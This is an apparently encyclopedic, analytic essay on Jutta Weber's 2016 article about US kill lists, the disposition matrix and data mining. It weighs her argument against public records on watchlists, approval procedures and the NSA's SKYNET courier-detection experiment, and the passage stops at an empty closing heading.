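# Jutta Weber's "Keep adding" (2016) on kill lists, drone warfare and databases

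## Jutta Weber's article and the kill lists it examines

*Keep Adding. Kill Lists, Drone Warfare and the Politics of Databases* is an article by Jutta Weber, a philosopher of technology and professor of media studies at Paderborn University in Germany. It appeared in February 2016 in the journal *Environment and Planning D: Society and Space* (volume 34, number 1, pages 107–125), in a special issue on the politics of lists. The article examines the US government's kill lists and the databases behind them. The lists name people whom the government has approved, or is considering, for killing or capture.

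Weber argues that such a database helps produce targets as well as store names that officials have picked elsewhere. Its users search huge collections of data for patterns that nobody specified in advance, a technique known as data mining, which leads them to gather ever more data and find ever more possible targets. In the abstract of *'Find, Fix, Finish'*, a talk on the same subject that September, Weber (2016) added that human and machine decisions become so entangled in the process that outsiders can hardly trace how someone became a target. This account of the article is based on Weber's own summaries and restatements and on works that cite it.

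Weber works in science and technology studies, which examines how technologies and societies shape each other. Re-Imagine Europe's profile *Jutta Weber* lists visiting professorships at Uppsala, Twente and Vienna. It also lists two research networks she leads with funding from the German research ministry, one of them on human control of autonomous weapons.

### Targeted killing after 2001

Targeted killing is a state's planned killing of selected people who are not in its custody. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government was wary of it. The Clinton administration passed up several chances to strike at Osama bin Laden. In 1998, after al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in East Africa, the administration deliberated at length before firing cruise missiles. Greg Miller of the Washington Post recounted this history in an October 2012 article, which the American Civil Liberties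 Union (ACLU, 2012) attached to a letter to a federal appeals court.

The legal groundwork for the kill lists goes back to the 1980s, when US government lawyers worked around a policy banning assassination. Smith (2022) traces this history in *Drones as Techno-legal Assemblages*, following the historian Markus Gunneflo. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the ban covered only illegal killing. The laws of war permit some killing, and they require less evidence about the target than a claim of self-defence does. W. Hays Parks, an army lawyer, applied the same reasoning to counterterrorist operations in peacetime.

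The CIA put the idea into practice in Yemen on 3 November 2002, when a drone strike on a suspected senior al-Qaeda figure killed all six people in a vehicle. Yemen's government had permitted the strike, but the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions called it a clear case of extrajudicial killing. The US government answered that the law of armed conflict allowed it. Lawyers still disagree. Mary O'Connell, one of the critics Smith cites, holds that a state may invoke self-defence only against an actual armed attack of some gravity. Michael Schmitt replies that a state may act earlier if it has found a terrorist leader and is unlikely to get another chance before the next attack.

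The CIA extended the programme to Pakistan in June 2004. Strikes there rose from 36 in 2008 to 122 in 2010, according to New America Foundation figures that Karen DeYoung reported in a companion article to Miller's. By August 2017, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had counted at least 3,734 confirmed drone strikes across the whole campaign and between 6,562 and 9,561 people killed, including 753 to 1,427 civilians (Suchman, Follis and Weber, 2017, *Tracking and Targeting*). The width of these ranges reflects how little information the US government released for checking them.

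Officials first treated the target lists as temporary emergency measures, but by 2012 they expected to keep using them for at least another decade. Miller describes a meeting at which Pakistan's army chief, General Ashfaq Parvez Kayani, asked the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff how the Americans could still be working through a "top 20" list after hundreds of strikes.

### The disposition matrix

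The Post's online headline for Miller's article described a new counterterrorism plan as a sign that the United States "intends to keep adding names" to its kill lists. Weber's title begins with "keep adding" and seems to echo the headline, though this is a guess based only on the wording.

The plan in the headline was the disposition matrix. The CIA and the Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), which runs the US military's most secret raids, each had a kill list, and the two overlapped. From about 2010 the National Counterterrorism Center, which gathers and shares threat data but has no forces of its own, developed a common database. Officials wanted one because President Obama had closed the CIA's secret prisons, and agencies had to improvise when a suspect turned up somewhere a drone could not strike. "We had a disposition problem," a former official who had helped develop the matrix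 told Miller.

The database held each suspect's biography, locations, known associates and organisations. The geographers Ian Shaw and Majed Akhter call these files electronic targeting folders in their 2014 article *The Dronification of State Violence*. The matrix also listed how to deal with each suspect, whether by sealed indictment, extradition request, capture operation or drone patrol. The choice depended on where the suspect appeared. The former official explained that the Saudis would help arrest a suspect in Saudi Arabia, that a suspect on the way to Somalia could be captured by ship, and that one in Yemen could either be killed or be arrested by the Yemenis.

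Officials often cited the case of Ahmed Abdulkadir Warsame. US forces captured him off the coast of Yemen in 2011 and held him aboard a ship for two months. The Justice Department then took custody of him and charged him in New York. In such a case, the matrix was meant to show which naval vessels were nearby and which charges prosecutors should prepare. Much of the matrix was therefore a plan for arrests, which is easy to miss when it is called a "kill list".

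Accounts differ on how far the lists merged. Miller wrote that the center designed the matrix to "augment" the CIA and JSOC lists, and that the result was a single database. Shaw and Akhter say it unified the lists and thereby centralised power over life and death in the White House. Weber (2024), in *»Eine sorgfältig konstruierte Maschine der Gewalt«* ("A Carefully Constructed Machine of Violence"), quotes and adopts their description. She also names the FBI's Terrorist Screening Database as a source for the entries, whereas the officials in Miller's account spoke only of "al-Qaeda databases".

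### Who approved the names

According to Miller, the review narrowed the names in stages, starting with contributions from about half a dozen agencies. Staff at the counterterrorism center selected names from the databases using criteria set by the White House. The criteria were secret but concerned questions such as who the operational leaders were. Every three months, the staff reviewed the results with analysts from the CIA, the State Department and JSOC. Unless someone objected, which officials said was rare, the names went to a panel led by John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, who passed them to the president.

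Obama approved the criteria and signed off on strikes outside Pakistan, while the CIA director decided when to fire inside Pakistan. The CIA and JSOC could also strike people whose names they did not know, based on their behaviour. The White House reviewed the criteria for these "signature strikes" in the same way.

The final kill lists were short. In late 2012 the list for Pakistan had fewer than 10 al-Qaeda targets, down from as many as two dozen, and the one for Yemen had ranged from 10 to 15. Officials said the numbers changed as they adjusted the criteria, and a former official doubted that the current number four was as good as the number four of seven years before. At this stage, "keep adding" meant replacing names that strikes had removed, and the list stayed small. Any runaway growth of the kind Weber describes has to lie earlier in the process, in the databases from which analysts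 drew the names.

All of this came from current and former officials, most of them anonymous. Spokesmen for the White House, the CIA and the counterterrorism center declined to comment on the matrix. Some of Miller's sources said the government had not put the matrix into use because it was too cumbersome, while others called it a blueprint.

Official confirmation of the procedure, at least, came later. The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) is a secret guidance document of 22 May 2013 for operations outside the United States and "areas of active hostilities". The government released it, with redactions, in 2016. An agency that wanted to kill a particular person had to proceed as follows:

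1. The agency's general counsel confirmed that the person would be a lawful target.
2. The agency wrote a profile from all relevant intelligence and noted gaps and contradictory reports.
3. The counterterrorism center wrote its own assessment, and a working group of security officials assembled the package.
4. The deputy heads of the departments considered the case and reported their departments' positions.
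5. The head of the nominating agency could approve the killing if the other department heads agreed unanimously and the president had notice of it.

The president personally decided on a name only if the target was a US person or the department heads disagreed, though the wider operational plan also needed his approval. The guidance required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no non-combatant would be harmed. Capture took priority over killing wherever it was feasible, and officials had to review every approved name once a year.

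The government has therefore confirmed a procedure built on dossiers and meetings, but it has confirmed much less about the database. The legible sections on nominating people mention an Interagency Disposition Planning Group but no matrix or software, and the published text leaves blank the list of what each profile must contain. The Intercept complained in *White House Finally Releases Its Playbook for Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016) that readers still could not learn what kind of intelligence a decision to kill required. Testing Weber's thesis directly would require that information.

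Scholars have filled the gap with inferences, some of which the record does not support. Smith, citing Shaw, writes that computer analysis identifies the most important targets and that a committee under the president then chooses whom to kill. Miller's officials said that Brennan chaired the committee, and one said the president would never come to a deputies' meeting. They also described staff applying criteria and did not mention a computer ranking, though one may have existed. Weber's argument does not depend on the president chairing the committee, but it does depend on software having shaped the selection, and there is little public evidence about the matrix on that point.

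The law professor Chesney (2012), in *Kill Lists, the Disposition Matrix, and the Permanent War*, read the Post's story quite differently, calling the attention to the matrix "a bit of a red herring". He saw the matrix as a management tool that helped agencies carry out existing policy more efficiently. He thought it was useful because officials in different departments needed to know their options when a suspect surfaced, but that it was separate from the policy and did not determine it. Weber disputes the claim that the tool does not determine policy. If she is right, a tool for managing names can affect how many people are listed.

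### The rules under Trump and Biden

In her 2024 article, Weber states that Donald Trump abolished the matrix and returned authority over targeted killing to the military, and that Joe Biden brought the matrix back in modified form. Her source is the journalist Spencer Ackerman, whose article *Joe Biden's Disposition Matrix*, in the newsletter Forever Wars, uses the name for the review process in the 2013 guidance rather than for the database. Weber's statement is broadly true of that process, although Trump also passed authority to senior CIA leaders. Ackerman does not report that anyone dismantled or rebuilt the database, and agencies could have continued to keep files on suspects under either set of rules.

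Trump's rules for drone strikes, the Principles, Standards, and Procedures (PSP), date from his first year in office. Their text, the White House's *Trump Admin Standards for Drone Strikes 2017* (2017), states that they supersede Obama's guidance. According to the ACLU's *Trump's Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents' Unchecked License to Kill*, agency heads took primary responsibility for proposing and carrying out strikes, and the president could quickly give them more latitude on request.

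Biden replaced the PSP in October 2022. An official told the AP that the president now had to approve each suspect before the government added them to its target list. When the government released part of the text, Kokotakis (2023) explained that this rule applied everywhere except Iraq and Syria, as did the "near certainty" standard for protecting civilians. Operational plans also had to name the militant organisations the United States was targeting, whereas earlier rules had allowed unnamed "affiliates". But Forever Wars pointed to a large exception for strikes in defence of allied forces, which accounted for most US drone strikes in Somalia.

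These rules lasted a little over two years. On 30 January 2025 Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and reinstated the PSP, which has been the framework since, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes* (2025) reported that commanders would have more freedom to decide whom to target.

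The same White House report lists US uses of force during 2025 in Iran, Iraq, Nigeria, Somalia, Syria and Yemen, and in the Caribbean Sea and the Eastern Pacific. The military's attacks at sea, which began in September 2025, target drug trafficking groups that the government has designated as terrorist organisations. In the report, the government justifies those strikes by citing the president's constitutional powers and self-defence. It describes the targets as organisations and does not mention a list of individuals.

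Secrecy has returned to Yemen as well. In February 2026, *Is the U.S. Conducting Air Strikes Against Al Qaeda in Yemen?* (Sterman, 2026) drew attention to reports of new US drone strikes on al-Qaeda's branch there, which officials denied. The killings at sea were still in dispute on 1 December 2026. In *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea*, published that day, Bert (2026), a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, urged Congress to end them through the annual defence authorisation act.

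## Weber's argument that databases make kill lists grow

Weber's argument is about the stage before officials decide on names, when analysts collect data and search it for people to nominate. The argument depends partly on how databases store information and how analysts search them.

### Databases and data mining

A relational database stores information in tables whose columns a designer fixes in advance. One table might list people, with their names, dates of birth and nationalities. Another might list phone calls, with the two numbers and the time. Shared identifiers, such as a phone number or a record number, link the tables, so an analyst can find which people on file called a certain number in May. This design keeps records consistent, but the database cannot store a new kind of information, such as a drone video, until someone adds a place for it. Merging several databases is also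 laborious. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Terrorist Screening Center* (2005) reports that when officials combined the US terrorist watchlists, a major challenge was fitting different types of information in varying formats into one system.

A post-relational database has no fixed set of tables. Programmers often call it NoSQL, after SQL, the usual query language of relational databases. One person's record can hold three phone numbers and a video, while another holds only a nickname and an intercepted message. Staff can load the material first and decide later what to look for, but they usually lose some of the checks that keep records uniform.

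Data mining is a way of searching both kinds of database. Unlike an ordinary query, it doesn't require the analyst to know what to ask for. Software compares large numbers of records and might find that people who often change SIM cards also tend to travel at night. An analyst can then search the whole collection for other people who fit the pattern.

The FBI planned something similar for its Investigative Data Warehouse, which combined more than fifty datasets and ran on relational database servers. The digital rights group EFF (2009) reported that the bureau wanted to do more "link analysis", which starts from a suspect and looks for people connected to them. It also wanted to start "pattern analysis", which looks for behaviour that might predict a crime. Because pattern analysis doesn't need a suspect to start from, it can flag anyone in the data.

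### The argument in steps

Weber set out her reasoning again in her 2024 article, with references back to the 2016 one. Arranged as premises and a conclusion, it runs as follows:

1. Analysts are looking for a threat that they cannot define exactly. Terrorism has no legally binding international definition, US agencies use different ones, and the analysts also hope to find dangers that nobody has yet imagined.
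2. They therefore search for correlations, meaning things that tend to occur together, and not for causes. In a sentence that the 2024 article quotes from page 109 of the 2016 one, Weber says this approach assumes that a possible correlation from the past will turn up again some day.
3. A larger collection offers more possible correlations, which gives agencies a reason to keep collecting data and to merge their lists.
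4. Analysts fear missing someone, so they set very broad search criteria.
5. Data, suspects and possible targets therefore multiply, even if no politician has ordered a longer list.

Weber writes that both political strategies and the inner logic of data mining drove the merging of the lists.

Suppose militants in a district often travel between the same three villages, and a taxi driver makes the same trips for paying passengers. A search for people whose movements correlate with the militants' will also find the driver. An investigator who asked what caused each person to travel could tell the driver from the militants.

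Weber uses the term "technorationality" for the way of reasoning built into a technology and its use. In data mining, she finds one that works by "systematised tinkering", or automated trial and error. Software repeatedly combines data, including in very unlikely ways, until something useful appears. In her 2016 abstract, Weber describes this search as open-ended and says that recombination replaces causal explanation. The 2024 article adds that errors are part of how such systems optimise themselves. Weber cites the international relations scholar Marijn Hoijtink, who argues that militaries with an experimental approach to war can treat any result, even a failure, as a gain in data. A wrong identification would then be a reason to adjust the search and run it again, and the process would have no obvious stopping point.

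The claim that more data allow more correlations depends on what kind of data are added. If a database records 100 attributes of each person, software can compare 4,950 pairs of attributes. With 1,000 attributes there are 499,500 pairs, and many more of them will correlate by chance. Adding more people, however, makes it easier to tell a chance correlation from a real one. Weber could answer that agencies add both people and attributes, and that they have few confirmed terrorists to check a pattern against.

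### Two invented examples

According to Weber, searches in the disposition matrix often extend two or three steps from a suspect, though she gives no source for this. An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such a search can spread. Suppose that everyone has 50 contacts and that no two people share a contact except the person who connects them. One suspect leads to 50 people at the first step. Each of them has 49 other contacts, which adds 2,450 people at the second step. Each of those people has another 49, which adds 120,050 at the third.

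Real circles of friends overlap, so the true figures would be lower. The figures also depend heavily on the analyst's criteria. If the analyst follows only five frequent contacts per person, the third step reaches 80 people. If better phone records show 100 contacts per person, it reaches 980,100. Weber notes that link analysis often treats people as more suspicious the more often they contact a suspect. Such a rule shortens the list but tends to keep relatives and friends on it.

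In the second example, which concerns errors, 100 of 1,000,000 people are real suspects. A test catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Analysts worry about the ten suspects it missed and loosen the test, which then catches 95% of the suspects but wrongly flags 2% of everyone else.

| | Original test | Loosened test |
|---|---|---|
| Real suspects flagged | 90 | 95 |
| Other people flagged (false positives) | 9,999 | 19,998 |
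| Share of flagged people who are real suspects | about 1 in 112 | about 1 in 212 |

The analysts have gained five real suspects and 9,999 false ones. Both tests look accurate in percentage terms, but nearly all the people they flag are innocent because real suspects are so rare. In both examples, though, the test produces a pool of people for analysts to investigate, and those people end up on a kill list only if someone treats a flag as a reason to kill.

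### The growth of the US watchlist

Weber writes that the Terrorist Screening Database, the FBI-run watchlist she names as a source for the matrix, holds about two million people and has doubled in six years. She took this from CBS News' *U.S. terrorist watchlist grows to 2 million people* (2023), which reported about 120,000 people in December 2003, 1.16 million in 2017 and about 2 million at the end of 2023. The increase from 2017 to 2023 is about 72%, which CBS called "nearly" doubling.

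Weber also writes that tens of thousands of people complained about being on the list and that 98% of them were false positives. According to the CBS report, however, these people complained that officials had treated them like terrorist suspects, and 98% of them had names similar to names in the database. Most were not on the list themselves. The figure is therefore evidence of a serious problem with matching names at airports and elsewhere, but it does not measure how many people on the list are harmless, and it has nothing to do with data mining.

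Other details in the CBS report support Weber better. A Stanford doctoral student spent nine years in court before the FBI admitted that an agent had put her on the list by ticking the wrong box. Officials acknowledged that they should probably remove some names but lacked the staff to check every file regularly. Russ Travers, who helped create the list, was sure that it included many dead people. A list will grow if names are easy to add and there are too few staff to remove them. The FBI had, however, recently begun to require more identifying information, and said it would remove people whose files contained too little information.

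Much of the growth has causes other than software. The watchlist draws on the Terrorist Identities Datamart Environment (TIDE), a classified database at the National Counterterrorism Center that grew from about 550,000 people in March 2010 to 1.1 million at the end of 2013. PBS's *U.S. database of suspected terrorists doubled in recent years* (2014) attributes this to intelligence agencies submitting names more often after a near-miss attack in 2009. The staff also took pride in the total. The Intercept's *Watch Commander* (2014) quotes a classified document that called the first million "a milestone" and credited it to the unit's "hard work and dedication".

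Giaritelli (2026) reported in *12,000 suspected terrorists anticipated at US border in 2026* that US border officers were on course to encounter 12,292 known or suspected terrorists in 2026, about sixteen times as many as before, because the Trump administration had designated drug cartels as terrorist groups. These are encounters, not new names on the watchlist, but they show how far a count can rise after one political decision.

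The agencies' reaction to the 2009 attack fits Weber's premise that fear of missing someone widens the criteria, and the cartel designations fit her premise that the definition of terrorism is elastic. Neither case shows that people were added to a list because of data mining. A growing database also does not automatically produce a growing kill list. While TIDE was doubling, the kill list for Pakistan was short and had shrunk.

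### Human review between the database and the kill list

One reason may be the people who review the names. Gregory McNeal, a law professor at Pepperdine University, described their work in a 2013 series for Lawfare, a website on national security law. In *How to Make A Kill-List*, he explains that analysts do not list everyone they believe they can legally kill. They ask what a person contributes to the enemy group and how easily the group could replace that person. If a group has ten equally skilled bomb makers, killing one disrupts it only briefly, even though training a new one may take a long time.

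According to Lawfare's *Kill-List Baseball Cards and the Targeting Paper Trail*, agencies reviewing a nomination consider whether they have identified the person correctly, what harm the killing might do to bystanders and what intelligence they would lose. People who did not collect the information review it independently. Officials also ask whether the death would serve national policy or help the enemy recruit. Senior officials often vote based on what they call a "baseball card", a one-page slide with a photograph and a summary of the evidence.

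McNeal considered this process a real check on mistakes, but he conceded points that support Weber's argument. He admitted that, under broad legal authority and broad criteria, every person eventually seems to contribute something to the enemy. Network analysis can also make minor figures look important. His example, in Lawfare's *Kill-Lists and Network Analysis*, is Osama bin Laden's courier, whose death would have cut bin Laden off from the rest of al-Qaeda. The same post describes analysts feeding information into computer systems that cross-reference thousands of data points, which outsiders can hardly check. Senior officials who see only the slide rely on others to have removed the weak cases.

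Suppose that reviewers check everyone flagged by the invented test for suspects, keep every real suspect and clear 99 of every 100 innocent people. About 100 innocent people would remain on the list from the original test and about 200 on the list from the loosened one. Review would make both lists far shorter, but loosening the test would still double the number of innocent people who remain. Weber could add that reviewers get worse when they have more files to read. She suspects that Israeli military lawyers, who have very many targets to review, have little time for each, and that they may accept results they do not fully understand because the system seems scientific.

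Weber's reply is weaker if officials keep the final list to a set length, as the small numbers for Pakistan and Yemen suggest they may have done. A larger pool of suspects would then change who is on the list and how quickly officials can replace those killed, but not how many names are on it at one time.

### A unit that produced targets without much data mining

Jon Lindsay, a scholar at the University of Toronto, served from 2007 to 2008 as a naval reservist on the headquarters staff of a special operations task force in Anbar, in western Iraq. Over six months he followed more than 200 raids, in which the unit captured over 300 people. The unit used drones only for surveillance. In *Target Practice*, Lindsay (2017) found that the unit's culture shaped its targeting more than its technology did.

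Officially, the commander set priorities and analysts then identified the most important people. In practice, field teams began with men whom earlier units, Iraqi forces or informants considered "bad guys", and headquarters justified the choices afterwards. Headquarters kept a top-ten list, which it divided evenly among its three field units to avoid seeming to favour one. Analysts and commandos added more targets whenever they followed up a lead from an informant, a tribal leader or an intercepted call.

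The unit's computers could not have selected anyone. Its server held over a million files and gained 526 a day on average, half of them duplicates, and the search engines were nearly useless. Analysts built network diagrams according to their own rules. One of them entered sheep in the "person" category to track animals that a shepherd was using to smuggle weapons. Much of the diagrams' meaning lay in the layout of the icons, which network-analysis algorithms could not use.

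Lindsay traces the steady supply of targets to the Navy SEALs, the commandos who dominated the unit. They preferred raids to working with local leaders, and analysts, who had lower status, felt pressure to give them targets. The unit had better means of building a case against someone than of checking it. It also mattered who the legal officer was, since one looked for reasons to refuse missions and the next looked for ways to approve them. Lindsay concludes that technology did "enable and amplify" the problem but did not create it.

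Lindsay's account covers one unit, and he acknowledges his own bias, since he was responsible for the work with local people that the SEALs neglected. The unit also chose its own targets in a war zone. He thinks drone operations may allow better oversight because they leave more records for others to review, and he notes that leaked files can show officials checking for errors as well as a "killing machine".

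Weber can accept most of Lindsay's account. She also describes human and machine decisions as entangled, and a unit with such disordered files cannot show what effective data mining would do. But Lindsay's case shows that a target list can keep refilling without effective data mining. Data mining may speed up that process, but finding out how much would require comparing units with similar aims and different software.

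### What is public about the matrix's design

Weber describes the matrix as a flexible database of structured and unstructured data that algorithms can search for patterns. The government has not published the matrix's technical design. The best public support for her description is McNeal's list of what the targeting folders contained: reports from informants, intercepted communications, images, floor plans, and diagrams of a person's contacts. A post-relational database would suit this mixture, but a relational one could also store it, with the reports and images as attached files.

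The public record is more detailed on TIDE, and it complicates Weber's account. The technology magazine eWeek reported that the contractor Lockheed Martin had built TIDE as a relational database. According to congressional staff, only about 60% of the data in the CIA cables sent to the center reached TIDE. Route Fifty's *Off the rails?* (2008) reported that 295 of its 463 tables had no documentation. According to Nextgov's *Lawmaker* (2008), Brad Miller, who chaired the congressional subcommittee investigating the system, wrote that TIDE did not use text searches.

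The center had started a $500 million project called Railhead to improve and eventually replace TIDE. Miller complained in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Technical flaws hinder terrorist watch list* that Railhead could not even "find the dots", let alone connect them. The center replied that it had lost none of its ability to manage and share terrorist information during the project.

Weber could answer that all this was in 2008, about two years before work on the matrix began, and that TIDE is a different database. TIDE's troubles also gave the center a good reason to want something more flexible, which makes her description plausible but doesn't show what the center built.

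Weber gives a second defence in her 2024 article. The Israeli army has denied using AI to identify terrorists, and she responds that even a simple database without data mining would sharply increase the number of suspects, because its categories are bound to be vague. Her claim that lists grow could then hold even if the denial is true, but the software would explain less of the growth. If vague categories are enough, a list kept in an old relational database, or even on index cards, would grow too, and data mining would mainly affect how fast it grew.

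## From identifying known people to anticipating unknown threats

Data mining may change both who ends up on a list and how many people do. In her 2016 abstract, Weber wrote that it fosters the production of "possible future targets". How far US targeting moved in that direction depends on whether analysts were trying to locate a named person, judge whether an unnamed person behaved like a militant, or predict who might become a threat.

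### Named people, suspicious behaviour and future threats

A strike on a named person starts from an approved list. The military's list for Afghanistan had 744 names in September 2010, many more than the lists for Pakistan and Yemen. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush*, which draws on leaked military documents, reports that on 30 October 2012 officers asked permission to kill Qari Munib, whom they described as a Taliban subcommander in Kunar province. They needed a match with intercepted signals, a video lock on him and a visual identification within 24 hours of the strike.

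Within a week, a drone crew was watching five men at a compound where Munib often slept. Analysts matched one of them, a man in a white cap, to signals linked to Munib, and the crew fired. The military's summary recorded one enemy dead but left open whether he was Munib. Five days later NATO announced that Afghan and coalition troops had killed Munib the day before.

Looking for a named person often means looking for a phone. Jeremy Scahill and Glenn Greenwald, journalists interviewed by Democracy Now!, reported that US forces had fired at a tracked phone or SIM card without knowing whether the intended target was carrying it. Such a strike falls between one on a named person and one on an unidentified person, because the target is named but the person killed may be someone else. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, had a unit for locating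 phones. The unit's motto was "We Track 'Em, You Whack 'Em," according to Geographical Imaginations, the geographer Derek Gregory's blog.

In signature strikes, officials asked whether a person's behaviour or associations resembled a militant's. Suchman and colleagues write that the CIA's programme moved from targeting named individuals to signature strikes. It is unclear how much software contributed. *Deadly Algorithms*, an article in Radical Philosophy, describes the use of data analytics to establish what "terrorist" behaviour looks like and match it to people on the ground. *Killer algorithms*, an opinion piece in The Jordan Times, argues that for strikes in Yemen, people "almost certainly" fired on the recommendation of software, because the United States had few informants there and relied on intercepted signals. This is an inference, since the government kept its criteria for signature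 strikes secret.

A search for future threats can pick out someone who has not yet done anything. The US government required a "continuing, imminent threat" and did not claim a right to kill on a forecast alone, but it read those words broadly. *What The Intercept Found in "The Drone Papers"* (Jurecic, 2015) reports that by 2013, JSOC had 60 days to strike a target after approval. A window that long places the threat somewhere between a present danger and a predicted one.

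### How pattern-of-life analysis works

Pattern-of-life analysis is the study of a person's or group's movements, contacts and routines to infer who they are or what they may do. Analysts can use it for any of the three questions. A leaked presentation, The Intercept's *SKYNET: Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics* (2015), shows how the NSA did it with Pakistani phone records in a programme called SKYNET:

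1. Software collects call records, which show when a phone used a particular mast, and joins them into journeys.
2. It notes habits such as overnight trips, visits to airports, taking only incoming calls, and often changing SIM cards or switching the phone off.
3. Analysts look for phones that fit a profile. One profile was travel to or from Peshawar every other Sunday.
4. They check which other phones were near the same mast at the time of a possible meeting, and whether a "sidekick" made the whole journey too.
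5. They review the results, set priorities and repeat the procedure with the phones they have found.

Each search supplies starting points for the next, which supports Weber's account of growth. But the analysts knew roughly what route the couriers took from the targets' own descriptions, and searching for people who follow a known route is closer to an ordinary query than to data mining.

Drone video adds information about what people do when they arrive. Letitia Long, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, promoted this combination of sources in 2013 as "activity-based intelligence". She quoted a defence contractor's technologist, who wrote that where friend and enemy look alike, "it is by their actions that enemies are visible". Suchman (2020) objects in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* that the method reduces activity to movement, and movement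 to machine-readable changes between video frames. Even perfect location data would not show an analyst why someone made a journey, as with the taxi driver who shares the militants' route.

### Possibility and probability

Weber calls the reasoning behind such searches possibilistic, which means acting on what could happen without estimating how likely it is. This reasoning often goes with preemption, which is acting against a threat before it takes definite form.

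An agency that reasons from probability might estimate that a flagged person has a one in a hundred chance of being a militant. It could weigh the danger of leaving that person alone against the risk of killing an innocent person, and decide to keep watching. New evidence could lower the estimate and close the case. An agency that asks only whether the person could be a militant will rarely find evidence that closes the case, because almost anyone could be one.

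The law of war contains a rule that works against possibilistic reasoning. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* quotes Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, under which anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. According to the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, customary law contains no such presumption, and commanders should decide in good faith on the information they have. The article also notes that belonging to a suspect network does not by itself make someone a lawful target. Phone records mostly show a person's contacts, but whether a civilian has joined the fighting depends largely on their conduct.

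Weber's 2016 abstract links open-ended searching to "a possibilistic, preemptive culture of technosecurity". In her 2024 article, Weber cites the 2016 article for the related point that security agencies facing unpredictable risks hope for a "technological fix", and again when she argues that they give up certainty to pursue "unknown unknowns". Louise Amoore's book *The Politics of Possibility*, which Weber cites, drew the contrast between possibility and probability earlier.

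In an article for the German magazine Ausdruck, Weber writes that machine learning systems calculate people's behaviour using probabilities, which fits this contrast poorly. Both descriptions can be right if they apply to different stages. Software might estimate how closely someone resembles known suspects, while officials act on the mere possibility of an attack. But then the possibilistic reasoning comes from policy, which weakens Weber's claim that it belongs to the logic of data mining.

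### SKYNET's search for couriers

A second set of NSA slides, dated 5 June 2012, describes one such system in more detail. According to The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), the team was looking for couriers carrying messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. It had records for about 55 million phones that had been seen in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, and described each phone by 80 features of its use and travel. It knew of only seven courier phones, counting each pair of phone number and SIM identity as one phone.

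To test a method, the team held back each of the seven courier phones in turn, trained the software on the other six and checked how highly it scored the missing one. For comparison, the team used 100,000 random phones, whose owners it assumed were innocent.

The team first looked for phones that resembled the average courier phone. It then tried a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each sorting phones through a series of yes-or-no tests. Finally, it added training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the phone numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. The table gives the error rates when each method missed half the couriers. The last column applies those rates to all 55 million phones.

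| Method | Other phones wrongly flagged | Equivalent among 55 million |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to the average courier phone | 20% | 11,000,000 |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest with extra examples | 0.008% | 4,400 |

Even the best rate would produce thousands of false positives, and little evidence supports it. There were only seven courier phones, so finding one more or one fewer changes the share missed by 14 percentage points. The extra examples were not confirmed couriers, and the team had chosen them partly for the kind of travel it wanted the software to detect. Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Ars Technica that a flaw in the training made the results scientifically unsound. According to Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016), he objected that the agency had too few known cases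 for training and testing.

When the team ran the final version on all 55 million phones, the NSA was already monitoring six of the 100 with the highest scores. A random selection of 100 phones would have included about 0.13 monitored phones on average. This result shows only that the software's scores matched some of the agency's earlier suspicions, although the team took it as a sign that it was on the right track. Members of Pakistan's intelligence service also scored highly, according to The Intercept (2015).

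Of the phones that travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden and received his taped messages, so his journeys could well have resembled a courier's. The slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied, and the presentation contained no evidence for the label. The slide also listed his number in TIDE, the classified database behind the watchlist, so officials had apparently suspected him before SKYNET scored him.

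Zaidan's case supports Weber's criticism of correlation, because the software could not distinguish a reporter's reasons for travelling from a courier's. Other features of SKYNET fit her account less well. The team looked for one specific kind of person and measured its errors. It also reported results at a setting that missed half the couriers in exchange for fewer false alarms, whereas Weber expects fear of missing someone to widen the search. But this was an experiment, and the agency may have chosen a different setting for operations.

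### Did the scores lead to strikes?

The dispute over SKYNET began in February 2016, when Ars Technica published an article by Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup. Its headline, reproduced by the Benton Institute, was "The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people", which suggested that the programme was choosing whom to kill. The article quoted Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, as saying "we kill people based on metadata." Metadata are records of who called whom, when and where, without the content of the calls. Hayden's remark does not settle whether SKYNET chose targets, because it would also apply to a strike on a named person whom the NSA had located by phone.

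Critics replied that the slides presented an experiment. Gerwitz (2016), in *Bureaucratic Agency*, summarised their case that the programme produced leads for tracking an organisation, and that these leads were probably not targets themselves. A courier is often more useful alive, and the CIA found bin Laden by following one. The NSA's other SKYNET presentation also supports the critics, because it lists the courier model as one tool among many and requires a "human in the loop" to assess the reports.

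Just Security's article takes a position between the two, saying that software alone is unlikely to have selected targets and that metadata analysis was more likely one of several sources for human decisions. That is the most plausible reading, but nobody outside the government knows how much a score influenced those decisions. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about how it used information on the people SKYNET identified.

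Weber's 2024 article presents leaked documents about SKYNET as describing the killing of innocent people on the basis of metadata, but the slides describe a search for couriers and do not mention a strike.

### Who made the decision?

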